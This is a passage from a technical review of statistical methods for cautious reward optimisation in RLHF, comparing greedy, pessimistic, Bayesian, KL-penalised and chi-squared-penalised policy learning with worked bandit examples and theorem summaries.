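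RA-PbRL can apply CVaR once to the total reward (static) or again at every step (nested). Suppose one coin flip picks a branch and a second picks the reward, which is 0 or 3 in the first branch and 1 or 2 in the second. Static CVaR at 50% averages the two worst totals, 0 and 1, and gives 0.5. Nested CVaR takes the worse reward in each branch, again 0 and 1, then the worse of those, and gives 0. For the static version, Zhao and colleagues prove that the total shortfall after k rounds grows roughly as √k/α, where α is the fraction of worst outcomes averaged. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but more slowly when α is smaller. Their experiments used a four-state problem and a simulated running robot, not language models.

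### High-confidence safety constraints

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, check the finished policy. Their method, HC-RLHF, learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then splits the prompts into two sets. It uses one set to train a policy that maximises reward while satisfying

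average cost + K_δ · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ threshold

The multiplier K_δ is deliberately large, so that the policy will probably pass a later test. In that test, the policy answers m prompts from the other set, and Student's t-distribution gives an upper bound on its average cost,

sample mean + t · (sample standard deviation)/√m

HC-RLHF returns the policy only if this bound is within the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

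The theorem bounds the probability of returning a policy whose average cost exceeds the threshold by δ. The test prompts are not used in training, so the smaller multiplier for a policy fixed in advance is enough. With 4,000 test answers and δ = 10%, the margin is only 0.02 standard deviations. The proof assumes that the sample mean is Gaussian, which is a good approximation for large samples unless extreme costs are very rare. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set.

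In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the constraint. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of doing as well. Every candidate passed the safety test, so these runs do not show how well the test catches bad ones. With Llama-3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost without a confidence margin. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for harmlessness on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29. For helpfulness, the figures were 55 and 30.

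The guarantee applies to the average cost, so a model can pass even if it occasionally gives very harmful answers. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a threshold of 0. The guarantee also covers only the learned cost, whose zero point is arbitrary in this case. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms and use only Bradley-Terry comparisons, which do not fix a zero point. The answers may therefore be harmful even if the test shows with high confidence that their average cost is below zero.

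## Are pessimistic methods guaranteed to do better than taking the estimates at face value?

In general, pessimistic methods are not guaranteed to do better than greedy optimisation, which takes the estimates at face value. They have the better guarantee when the data cover a good policy well and other policies badly, but they can do much worse when the best responses have the least data. This comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which also adds some caution, and assumes that nobody can collect more data.

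Much of the theory concerns the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses among options, called arms, that give noisy rewards. For a single prompt, the arms are the possible responses. Let n_a be the number of rewards observed for arm a, R(a) their average and r*(a) the true mean. If the noise has standard deviation 1, R(a) has standard error 1/√n_a.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with a ratio. For each prompt-response pair, they divide the probability that a policy produces the pair by the pair's share of the data. The largest ratio is the policy's coverage coefficient. A policy that always chooses an arm with half the data has a coefficient of 2, and one that always chooses an arm with 1% of the data has a coefficient of 100.

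Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only for the policy the learner is meant to match, usually the best one, whereas all-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy, including those that choose bad, rarely tested arms.

A short calculation shows why pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. Suppose every R(a) lies within κ/√n_a of r*(a). A rule gives each arm a score S(a) and chooses the arm â with the highest score. If a* is the best arm, the loss is

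r*(a*) − r*(â) = [S(â) − r*(â)] + [r*(a*) − S(a*)] + [S(a*) − S(â)]

The last bracket is never positive, because â has the highest score. The greedy rule uses S = R, so its loss is at most κ/√n_â + κ/√n_a*. Since â could be any arm, this bound is small only if every arm has many observations.

The pessimistic rule uses the score S(a) = R(a) − κ/√n_a. This score never exceeds the true reward, so S(â) − r*(â) is at most zero. S(a*) is at most 2κ/√n_a* below r*(a*). The loss is therefore at most 2κ/√n_a*, however little data the other arms have. This is the bandit version of the earlier bound on how much worse a penalised policy can do than a rival.

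In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use the same decomposition. They call the winner's curse term, S(â) − r*(â), the spurious correlation, and they call r*(a*) − S(a*) the intrinsic uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues' theorem covers problems with H successive decisions. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from each estimate of future reward. If the penalties cover the estimation errors, the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. When rewards and transitions are linear in p known features, the penalty for a feature vector φ is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. If the data also cover the best policy well, the loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. Jin and colleagues also prove that no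 method can improve on this bound by more than factors of p and H. Their assumptions allow the data collector to choose actions based on earlier results.

The bound grows with H², which matters if each token of a response counts as a decision, but H is 1 if the whole response counts as one action. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, a 2025 review, notes that variance-based penalties are less pessimistic than range-based ones in these problems too.

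### When the greedy rule fails

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit in which the best arm always pays 0.5, while every other arm pays 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.25. If 455 of 500 observations come from the best arm and one comes from each of 45 other arms, at least one of those 45 almost certainly paid 1. The greedy rule then chooses such an arm and loses 0.25 on average. With their penalty, the best arm's lower bound is about 0.39 and no other arm's is above −1.3, so the pessimistic rule chooses the best arm.

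For any loss below 0.3 and any sample size of at least 500, there is provably a bandit on which the greedy rule's average loss is that large, even when the best arm has over 90% of the data. The bandit can change with the sample size, so this result does not show that greedy keeps failing on a fixed problem as the data grows. The pessimistic rule's average loss is at most of order √(C* log(n·A)/n), where C* is the best arm's coverage coefficient, n is the total number of observations and A is the number of arms. The same argument bounds the rule's loss relative to any other well-covered arm, so it still does nearly as well as the best well-covered arm when the overall best arm is poorly covered.

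When C* is at least 2, no rule can do better than order √(C*/n) in the worst case. But when the best arm has more than half the data, imitation learning, which picks the most common arm and ignores the rewards, does better than using a lower bound. If the best arm has 80% of the data, the probability that the most common arm is the wrong one after 50 observations is at most about 1 in 70,000. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their bandit penalty is optimal both when the best arm has more than half the data and when C* is larger.

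With two or more prompts, the lower-bound rule is optimal for every C*, up to logarithmic factors. Its loss is of order √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n, where S is the number of distinct prompts. This guarantee is of little use for a language model, whose users keep sending new prompts, unless the reward model can generalise from one prompt to another.

### The same result for preference data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the theory to rewards learned from comparisons. The analysis assumes that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is θ*·φ(x, y), where φ is a known vector of p features. The greedy policy maximises the estimated reward θ̂·φ(x, y), where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ*.

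Each comparison reveals something about θ* only in the direction of the difference between the two responses' features. Let G be the average of zzᵀ over these differences z, and suppose for simplicity that G is invertible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error θ̂ − θ* has a G-norm of at most

ρ = C · √((p + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where C is a constant and n is the number of comparisons. The pessimistic estimator gives each policy the lowest value it could have under any θ within this distance of θ̂:

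θ̂·(φ_π − v) − ρ · ‖φ_π − v‖_{G⁻¹}

Here φ_π is the policy's average feature vector and v is a fixed reference vector. Without v, the penalty can be very large for a direction that all responses share and no comparison can measure. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

The policy that maximises this estimate loses at most 2ρ · ‖φ_π* − v‖_{G⁻¹} compared with the best policy π*. The bound again depends on coverage of only the best policy, and Zhu and colleagues prove that its dependence on p, n and coverage is optimal up to a constant.

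The constant γ can make the bound very loose. It equals 1/(2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)), where g is the largest possible gap between two rewards. The bound is proportional to 1/γ, which is about 22 for a gap of 3 and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. The bound loosens as the gap grows because, when one response nearly always wins, further comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9) to show that the greedy policy can fail. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better than response 2, but the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring response 2. The last column gives the estimates when the annotator does prefer response 2 and n is large. These estimates are finite only because the method limits the length of θ̂ to 2.

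| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate after the unlucky comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy then chooses response 1 and loses 1.0, so its average loss is at least about 0.27. This holds however large n becomes, because the extra comparisons never test the first feature.

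The pessimistic policy avoids the mistake. Response 1 differs from the reference, response 3, in the first feature. Only one comparison tests that feature, so response 1's penalty does not shrink as n grows. Response 4 differs from the reference only in the second feature, which all the other comparisons test, so its penalty shrinks as 1/√n. Annotators never saw response 4, but under a linear reward it is enough for the data to cover a good response's features.

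This result depends heavily on having the right features. For rewards that are not linear in their parameters, the error bound contains a term that does not shrink with more data, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether it can be removed. They also note that the method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. The greedy policy fails here because one direction gets only one comparison, no matter how large the dataset is. If every relevant direction received a fixed share of the comparisons, greedy optimisation would also eventually find the best policy.

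### One well-tested arm and fifty others

In the examples so far, the best option was well covered. Now suppose that one arm has 100 observations and fifty others have one each, all with noise of standard deviation 1. The first arm has a coverage coefficient of 1.5, and the others have coefficients of 150.

Suppose the tested arm's true mean is 0.8 and the others' is 0.5. The highest of the fifty single observations averages about 2.7, so the greedy rule nearly always picks an arm with a lucky observation and earns 0.3 less on average than the tested arm would. If the tested arm's mean is instead 0.2 and the others' is 0.9, the greedy rule still picks an arm with a lucky observation, but that arm is now better than the tested one by 0.7.

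The table adds two pessimistic rules, which subtract κ standard errors from each average. The value κ = 3.72 comes from the union bound over 51 arms at δ = 5%.

| Rule | Means 0.8 and 0.5: picks tested arm | Average loss | Means 0.2 and 0.9: picks tested arm | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | under 0.1% | 0.30 | under 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Pessimistic, κ = 2 | 41% | 0.18 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Pessimistic, κ = 3.72 | 99% | 0.00 | 81% | 0.57 |

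With κ = 3.72, the rule reliably picks the tested arm when that arm is good, but it also usually picks it when it is the worst of the 51. This can happen even when all the confidence bounds hold, because an arm with one observation has a lower bound nearly four points below its score. Even a true advantage of 0.7 is rarely enough for such an arm to be picked.

Part of this loss comes from penalising each arm separately. Suppose the rule can also choose a policy that picks one of the fifty barely tested arms at random. That policy's estimated reward is an average of fifty observations, so its standard error is 0.14. With this extra candidate and κ = 3.73, the rule picks the tested arm about 99% of the time when it is good and about 0.1% of the time when it is bad. The improvement depends on the fifty errors being independent.

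### Why worst-case analysis does not settle the matter

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

R(a) + α/√n_a

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours uncertain arms. The analysis fixes the number of observations per arm and takes the worst possible true means between 0 and 1. A rule is minimax optimal if its worst-case loss is as small as any rule's, up to a constant.

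Up to logarithmic factors, all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal as long as α is not too large in either direction. Their worst-case losses are of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-tested arm, and no rule can improve on that order. The 51-arm example suggests why, since its two versions have the same counts and a worst-case analysis therefore includes both the one where pessimism does badly and the one where greed does. In that example some arms have only one observation, so Xiao and colleagues' upper bound is far above 1, the largest possible loss, and minimax optimality means very little.

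This is consistent with the results of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who consider the worst case only among problems whose best arm is well covered. Pessimism has an advantage under that restriction, but not when any arm can be the best.

Xiao and colleagues then ask whether one rule could be nearly the best on every instance, meaning every combination of counts and true means. They compare each rule's loss with the lowest loss that any minimax-optimal rule achieves on the same instance. For two arms with Gaussian noise, every rule does worse than this standard on some instance, by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min. The proof uses two mirror-image instances. A rule that chooses arm 1 unless arm 2 leads by a clear margin very rarely errs when arm 1 is better, and the opposite rule does equally well when arm 2 is better, but no single rule can match both.

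The factor is huge, but both of the losses being compared can be negligible. With 50 observations of each arm, the instances in the proof have true means of 1 and 0, and the greedy rule picks the wrong arm about three times in ten million. So the theorem rules out a universally best rule, but it doesn't show that the choice of rule matters much on those instances.

### A criterion that favours pessimism

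To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues divide each loss by the difficulty of the instance. They define difficulty as the average error in estimating the best arm's true mean when we already know which arm is best. Difficulty is low if the best arm has many observations.

By this weighted criterion, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor of about √(log n), where n is the total number of observations. The greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an unlimited factor. In the 51-arm example, the difficulty is about 0.1 when the tested arm is best, so the greedy rule's loss of 0.30 counts heavily. When the tested arm is worst, the difficulty is several times higher, so the pessimistic rule's loss of 0.57 counts much less. The criterion therefore gives less weight to the losses that pessimism tends to cause. Xiao and colleagues present it as a description of when pessimism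 helps, which fairly reflects what they prove.

They also argue that pessimism does better on most instances when there are many arms. Suppose m of k arms have unlimited data, the rest have one observation each, and every set of m arms is equally likely to be the well-tested set. The upper bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is then lower than the optimistic rule's unless the well-tested arms are exactly the m worst. With ten arms, five of them well tested, the probability of that exception is 1 in 252. The same argument applies to the greedy rule.

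These comparisons use upper bounds, which can mislead. If only one arm is well tested, the pessimistic rule will usually choose that arm, which on average is no better than a typical one. The greedy rule's choice is on average slightly better than typical, because even a single observation provides some information. The pessimistic rule still has the better bound, because the greedy rule's bound allows for it choosing the worst arm.

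The simulations are better evidence. Xiao and colleagues gave a quarter or half of the arms plenty of data and measured the actual losses. The share of instances on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew, because a large random set of well-tested arms nearly always contains a good one, and a pessimistic method picks it. With two arms, pessimism and optimism each did best on half the instances.

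For language models, annotators usually compare answers from a model that developers have already trained to be helpful. The responses covered by the data are therefore probably better than typical text, which favours pessimism. But the data may contain few answers as good as developers want, and pessimism would then discourage the policy from producing them.

### The Bayesian case for greedy choice

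The guarantees above hold the true rewards fixed and treat the data as random. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the prior is correct, the average true reward of any arm, given the data, is its posterior mean. This is true even for an arm that the learner chose using the data, because the posterior takes the data into account. Choosing the arm with the highest posterior mean therefore gives the best average result, and no uncertainty penalty can improve it. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) derives this for linear rewards, and *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) favours greedy choice over pessimism for the same reason.

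Unlike a raw average, a posterior mean shrinks lucky scores towards the prior mean, and it doesn't favour a bad arm for being well tested. In the 51-arm example, if each arm has a Gaussian prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the posterior mean puts only 4% of its weight on a single observation and the rest on the prior mean. An average of 100 observations gets 80%. Maximising the posterior mean then picks the tested arm about 97% of the time when it is good and almost never when it is bad.

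A wrong prior can undo this. With a prior mean of 0.9 and the same spread, the rule picks a barely tested arm about 97% of the time even when the tested arm is better. With a very wide prior, the posterior means are close to the raw averages, so the winner's curse returns. A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood also gives raw estimates, so the Bayesian argument does not justify optimising its scores at face value.

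A prior can also reduce the need for coverage. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) studies posterior sampling, which draws one model of the environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. This method has no explicit penalty, yet its average loss depends only on how well the data cover policies that are optimal under models drawn from the prior. Maximising the posterior mean reward gives an average loss at least as low, so the same bound applies. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, proves that a prior linking the rewards of different actions can give an average loss of order 1/√n without data on every action.

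Petrik and colleagues go further and argue that lower confidence bounds are unsuitable for minimising regret, the gap between a policy's reward and the best available. They measure regret by the level it stays below with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In their counterexample, one arm has a known reward of 0 and the others are uncertain but better on average. If the others have posterior means of 3 and standard deviations of 1, any κ above 3 makes the pessimistic rule choose the known arm, although each alternative has a 99.9% chance of being better. Scaling up the means and standard deviations together increases the loss without limit.

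In their simulations, greedy choice did better than an existing lower-bound method, and they found no penalty weight that reversed this. Their own method did better still in most settings by minimising an upper bound on regret, partly by spreading probability over several arms as a hedge. The simulations measured regret under the posterior, so the results depend on the prior being right.

Pessimism is optimal for a different goal, even in a Bayesian analysis. Suppose a developer wants to maximise the reward that the chosen policy has a 95% probability of reaching. With a Gaussian posterior, the best policy is the one that maximises the posterior mean minus 1.64 posterior standard deviations. The multiplier does not grow with the number of arms or features, because the posterior already accounts for choosing the policy after seeing the data. The much larger values of κ derived earlier are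 needed for a guarantee that does not rely on a prior.

### Matching the rule to the goal

The guarantees differ mainly in what they count as a bad result.

| Goal | Rule that serves it | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Highest posterior mean | A correct prior |
| Small worst-case regret when the data cover the best policy | Lower confidence bound | Valid error bounds |
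| Small worst-case regret whichever policy is best | Greedy, pessimistic or optimistic, with little to choose between them | Enough data on every arm |
| Not falling below a baseline | Lower confidence bound on the gain over the baseline | Valid error bounds |

The last goal can be met even if the data don't cover the best policy. If the data support no improvement, the rule keeps the baseline, as proved earlier for the reference policy. Suppose the baseline in the 51-arm example always gives the tested arm. When that arm is good, greedy optimisation makes the policy worse by 0.3. When it is bad, the pessimistic rule usually misses an improvement of 0.7 but still meets the goal. That missed improvement adds to regret but doesn't affect a comparison with the baseline.

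## Does the ordinary KL penalty already provide enough caution?

The KL penalty provides enough caution when β is large compared with the range of the rewards and staying close to the reference policy is part of the goal. When β is small, or only the true reward matters, the policy can put most of its probability on one overestimated response despite the penalty. Theorems support both conclusions, and their results differ mainly because they use different criteria for evaluating policies.

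### The KL penalty as a worst case

KL-penalised training is already pessimistic in one precise sense. Suppose the true reward is R − Δ, so that Δ is the amount by which R overestimates each response. An imagined opponent may choose any Δ that satisfies

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. For any policy π, Jensen's inequality gives

E_π[Δ/β − log(π/π_ref)] ≤ log E_π[exp(Δ/β) · π_ref/π] ≤ log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 0

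So the opponent can lower the policy's average reward by at most β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Choosing Δ = β log(π/π_ref) reaches this limit, and therefore

E_π[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = lowest value of E_π[R − Δ] over all permitted Δ

KL-penalised training thus picks the policy with the best worst case, as in the ellipsoid argument but over a different set of possible rewards. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved for a general class of penalties that the optimal policy under the penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, described the set of rewards over which the worst case is taken for KL and related divergences. They consider the result especially relevant to rewards learned from human preferences, which are uncertain.

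Being optimal under the worst-case reward is a weak property here. At the KL optimum, that reward is β log Z for every response, so every other policy is optimal under it too. The guarantee on the true reward is more useful. If ε = R − r* is the actual error, then

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(ε/β)]

The last term is needed because the exponential gives more weight to overestimates, so even errors that average zero violate the opponent's condition. For Gaussian errors with variance s², this term equals s²/(2β). In the earlier example with equally good responses, s = 1 and β = 0.5, training raised the estimate by 2 points. Subtracting 1 for the KL term and 1 for the error term leaves a guaranteed gain of 0, which equals the true gain.

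This opponent can lower a response's reward by at most β log(1/p), where p is the response's probability under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.07 points for a response with probability 50% and 0.46 points for one with probability 1%. The limit is the same whether ten reward models agree about the response or disagree by five points.

Rarity is still a rough guide to uncertainty when annotators judge samples from the reference policy. A response with probability p appears about np times in n samples, so the standard error of its estimated reward is proportional to 1/√(np). But when p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the log(1/p) term in the KL penalty only doubles, while the standard error grows tenfold.

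### Why greedy estimates can be enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, under a KL penalty, greedy optimisation learns quickly without a pessimistic correction. They score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, E[r*] − β·KL, and measure how far it falls short of the best possible score.

If rewards lie in [0, 1], the factor exp(R/β) in the KL optimum lies between 1 and exp(η), where η = 1/β. Every candidate policy therefore gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability, so data that cover the reference policy also cover every candidate to some extent.

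The loss also depends on the square of the reward error:

loss ≤ η · E[(R − r*)²]

where the expectation uses the optimal policy for some reward between R and r*. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. Overestimating one of them by 0.2 costs 0.005, and overestimating it by 0.1 costs only a quarter as much. Near the optimum, a small change in the policy hardly affects the score. Without the KL term, a small error can switch the policy completely from one response to another, so the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

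The mean squared error of a well-specified reward model falls as 1/n, so a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². Pessimistic methods reach the same order but have to compute confidence bounds. For Bradley-Terry preferences, the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires

n ≥ 6η · exp(2η + 1) · C · log(F/δ) / ε

where C measures how well the data cover the reference policy and F is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true reward. The constant grows very quickly as β falls.

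| β | Largest increase in a response's probability, exp(η) | Factor in the theorem, exp(2η + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 148 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 1.3 billion |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

These values assume a reward range of 1. They depend only on the ratio of the range to β, so a range of 10 with β = 0.5 is equivalent to the last row.

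Wu and colleagues also prove that when training keeps collecting comparisons, the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, again with a factor of exp(η). Their simulations covered this online case, with six possible responses and η = 1. Greedy sampling did about as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, though its total loss was slightly higher. The exponential factor is small at η = 1, so the simulations do not test its effect.

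They leave open whether the factor is necessary. A simple example shows that plain greedy fitting can need about exp(η) comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives a rare response once in 485 million answers and an ordinary response otherwise, and both have true reward 0. If the rare response is missing from the reward model's training data, the model may extrapolate a reward of 1 for it. With β = 0.05, greedy optimisation then raises the rare response's probability to one half. This leaves the true reward unchanged but adds a needless KL penalty of 0.47. Even with 100 million comparisons sampled from the reference policy, there is a 66% chance that the rare response never appears.

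### What pessimism gains under a KL penalty

A pessimistic method would give the unseen response a low score and leave the policy almost unchanged. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove a general version of this advantage. They subtract an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward and then solve the usual KL-penalised problem. The number of samples needed is of order

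η · D² · log F / ε

where D² measures how far two reward functions that nearly agree on the data can still differ on the optimal policy's responses. The exponential factor is replaced by coverage of one policy. Earlier analyses had reached the 1/ε rate only with coverage of all policies, or had needed 1/ε² samples with coverage of one. Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a factor of η times the optimal policy's coverage coefficient. Their upper and lower bounds measure coverage differently, though, which leaves a gap between them.

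Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close the gap for tables of rewards. With S prompts, A responses per prompt and n noisy rewards, they show that the pessimistic method's loss is at most of order

the smaller of η·S·A·C/n and √(S·A·C/n)

up to logarithmic factors. Here C is the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, with the data drawn from the reference policy. They prove matching lower bounds for every strength of the KL penalty, so no other method can do much better in the worst case.

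The faster 1/n rate applies only while η is below about √(n/(S·A·C)), which means the target loss ε must be smaller than β. With β = 0.05, a target of 0.01 takes about a fifth as many samples as it would at the ordinary 1/ε² rate, but a target of 0.1 gets no benefit. As the KL penalty weakens, the problem approaches an ordinary bandit problem.

In the rare-response example, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so C = 1 and pessimism avoids the need for exponentially many samples. Pessimism helps much less when the best response is very rare under the reference policy. C can then be close to exp(η), and the lower bound shows that every method needs a correspondingly large amount of data. Like the earlier bounds for tables of rewards, these bounds are of little direct use for language models.

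These results concern KL(π ‖ π_ref), which mainly discourages the policy from giving responses that are rare under the reference. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse order, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly discourages dropping responses that the reference gives. It also obtains a 1/ε rate using pessimism, but the slower rate returns when the penalty is weak.

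### What Kang proves about greedy alignment

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates only the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest among those the reference policy can produce. The loss is the difference in true reward between that response and the best one.

The theorem assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, that they form a compact set, and that, for almost every prompt, each puts a single response ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin. If annotators compare responses sampled from the reference policy, the expected loss of an exact maximum-likelihood fit falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Reaching an expected loss of ε therefore requires on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. If greedy training collects new comparisons as it proceeds, the total expected loss over all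 rounds stays below a fixed limit.

The claim covers finding the best response, not the average quality of the randomised policy that KL-penalised training produces. Kang also does not compare greedy and pessimistic methods. The speed comes mostly from the fixed margin, because once the estimates are more accurate than the margin, a wrong choice becomes exponentially unlikely.

The rate can still be very slow when the best response is rare, because it depends on how much worse a wrong reward function fits comparisons drawn from the reference policy. If two candidate reward functions disagree only about a response that the reference policy produces with probability p, their difference in fit is at most proportional to p, and the exponent in Kang's bound is at most proportional to p². For a one-in-a-million response, the bound requires more than 10¹² comparisons.

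Kang's offline simulation had six equally likely responses and a true reward with a margin of at least 0.27. Across 200 datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons each, an exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.875 versus 0.656 on a log scale). None of the responses was rare, so the simulation did not include the case where pessimism should help most.

### A stronger penalty: chi-squared

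Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]

A short calculation connects this divergence to the uncertainty penalty. Suppose each response's score is an average of independent noisy ratings, and raters see n responses sampled from the reference policy. A response then receives about n·π_ref ratings, and its error variance is σ²/(n·π_ref), where σ² is the variance of one rating. For a policy change d, the squared Σ-norm is

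‖d‖²_Σ = (σ²/n) · Σ_y d²/π_ref = 2σ²D/n

In this setting, the chi-squared divergence is proportional to the variance of the estimated gain. For small changes, KL is almost equal to half the chi-squared divergence, which is why the KL penalty works well near the reference policy. For large changes, KL is far too small to reflect that variance. For a policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.1%, KL is 6.9, while half the chi-squared divergence is about 500.

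Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If z is the ratio π/π_ref, the reward at the KL optimum equals β log z plus a constant for each prompt, and DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Adding the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty changes the expression to β(z + log z) plus a constant for each prompt. Their method, χPO, uses this new expression, which takes one changed line of code, and also clips extreme values. It keeps the KL term because chi-squared alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which makes the substitution fail.

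The extra z makes the policy respond much less sharply to high scores. With rewards in [0, 1], at least one response has z ≤ 1, so the largest z satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05, a response's probability can rise at most 18-fold, compared with 485 million-fold under KL alone. The rare response from the earlier example would rise from one in 485 million to about one in 27 million.

The guarantee relies on Cauchy-Schwarz. If e is the reward model's error, centred for each prompt, then

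E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(C_π · m)

where C_π = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + 2D and m is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. The data make m small, and C_π shows how much the error can grow when the policy changes. Since √(C_π·m) is at most β·C_π + m/(4β), subtracting β·C_π leaves an overestimate of at most m/(4β), for every policy at once. A KL penalty gives no comparable protection because C_π can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

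With a suitable β, the true reward of the χPO policy falls short of any comparison policy π′ by at most order

V · exp(2R_max) · √(C_π′ · log(F/δ)/n)

Here F is the number of candidate policies, R_max is the range of true rewards and V limits the reward differences that the candidates imply. The bound depends on coverage of only the comparison policy. It assumes that the candidates include the penalised optimum and that annotators compare samples from the reference policy.

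The best β depends on C_π′, which developers do not know. If they choose β without knowing it, the bound is proportional to C_π′ instead of its square root. The factor exp(2R_max) reaches 485 million when R_max is 10. This factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, as does 1/γ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses to one prompt. The table shows their example with n = 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05.

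| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | KL policy | χPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

There is a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither response 2 nor response 3. In that case, the true and estimated rewards fit the data equally well, so fitting the reward model may produce the wrong one. The average true reward is 0.25 under the reference policy, 0.02 under the KL policy and 0.50 under χPO. Response 1 appears often in the data and wins most of its comparisons, yet the KL policy gives it far less probability than the reference policy does. Researchers have observed DPO lowering the probabilities of preferred responses in this way.

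β matters a great deal in this example. With β = 0.145, the KL policy's average true reward is 0.47, nearly as high as χPO's. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail for every β. They tested χPO against DPO on one summarisation task, so their case against the KL penalty is mainly mathematical.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail more completely if errors can be arbitrarily large. It considers heavy-tailed rewards, whose chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0.

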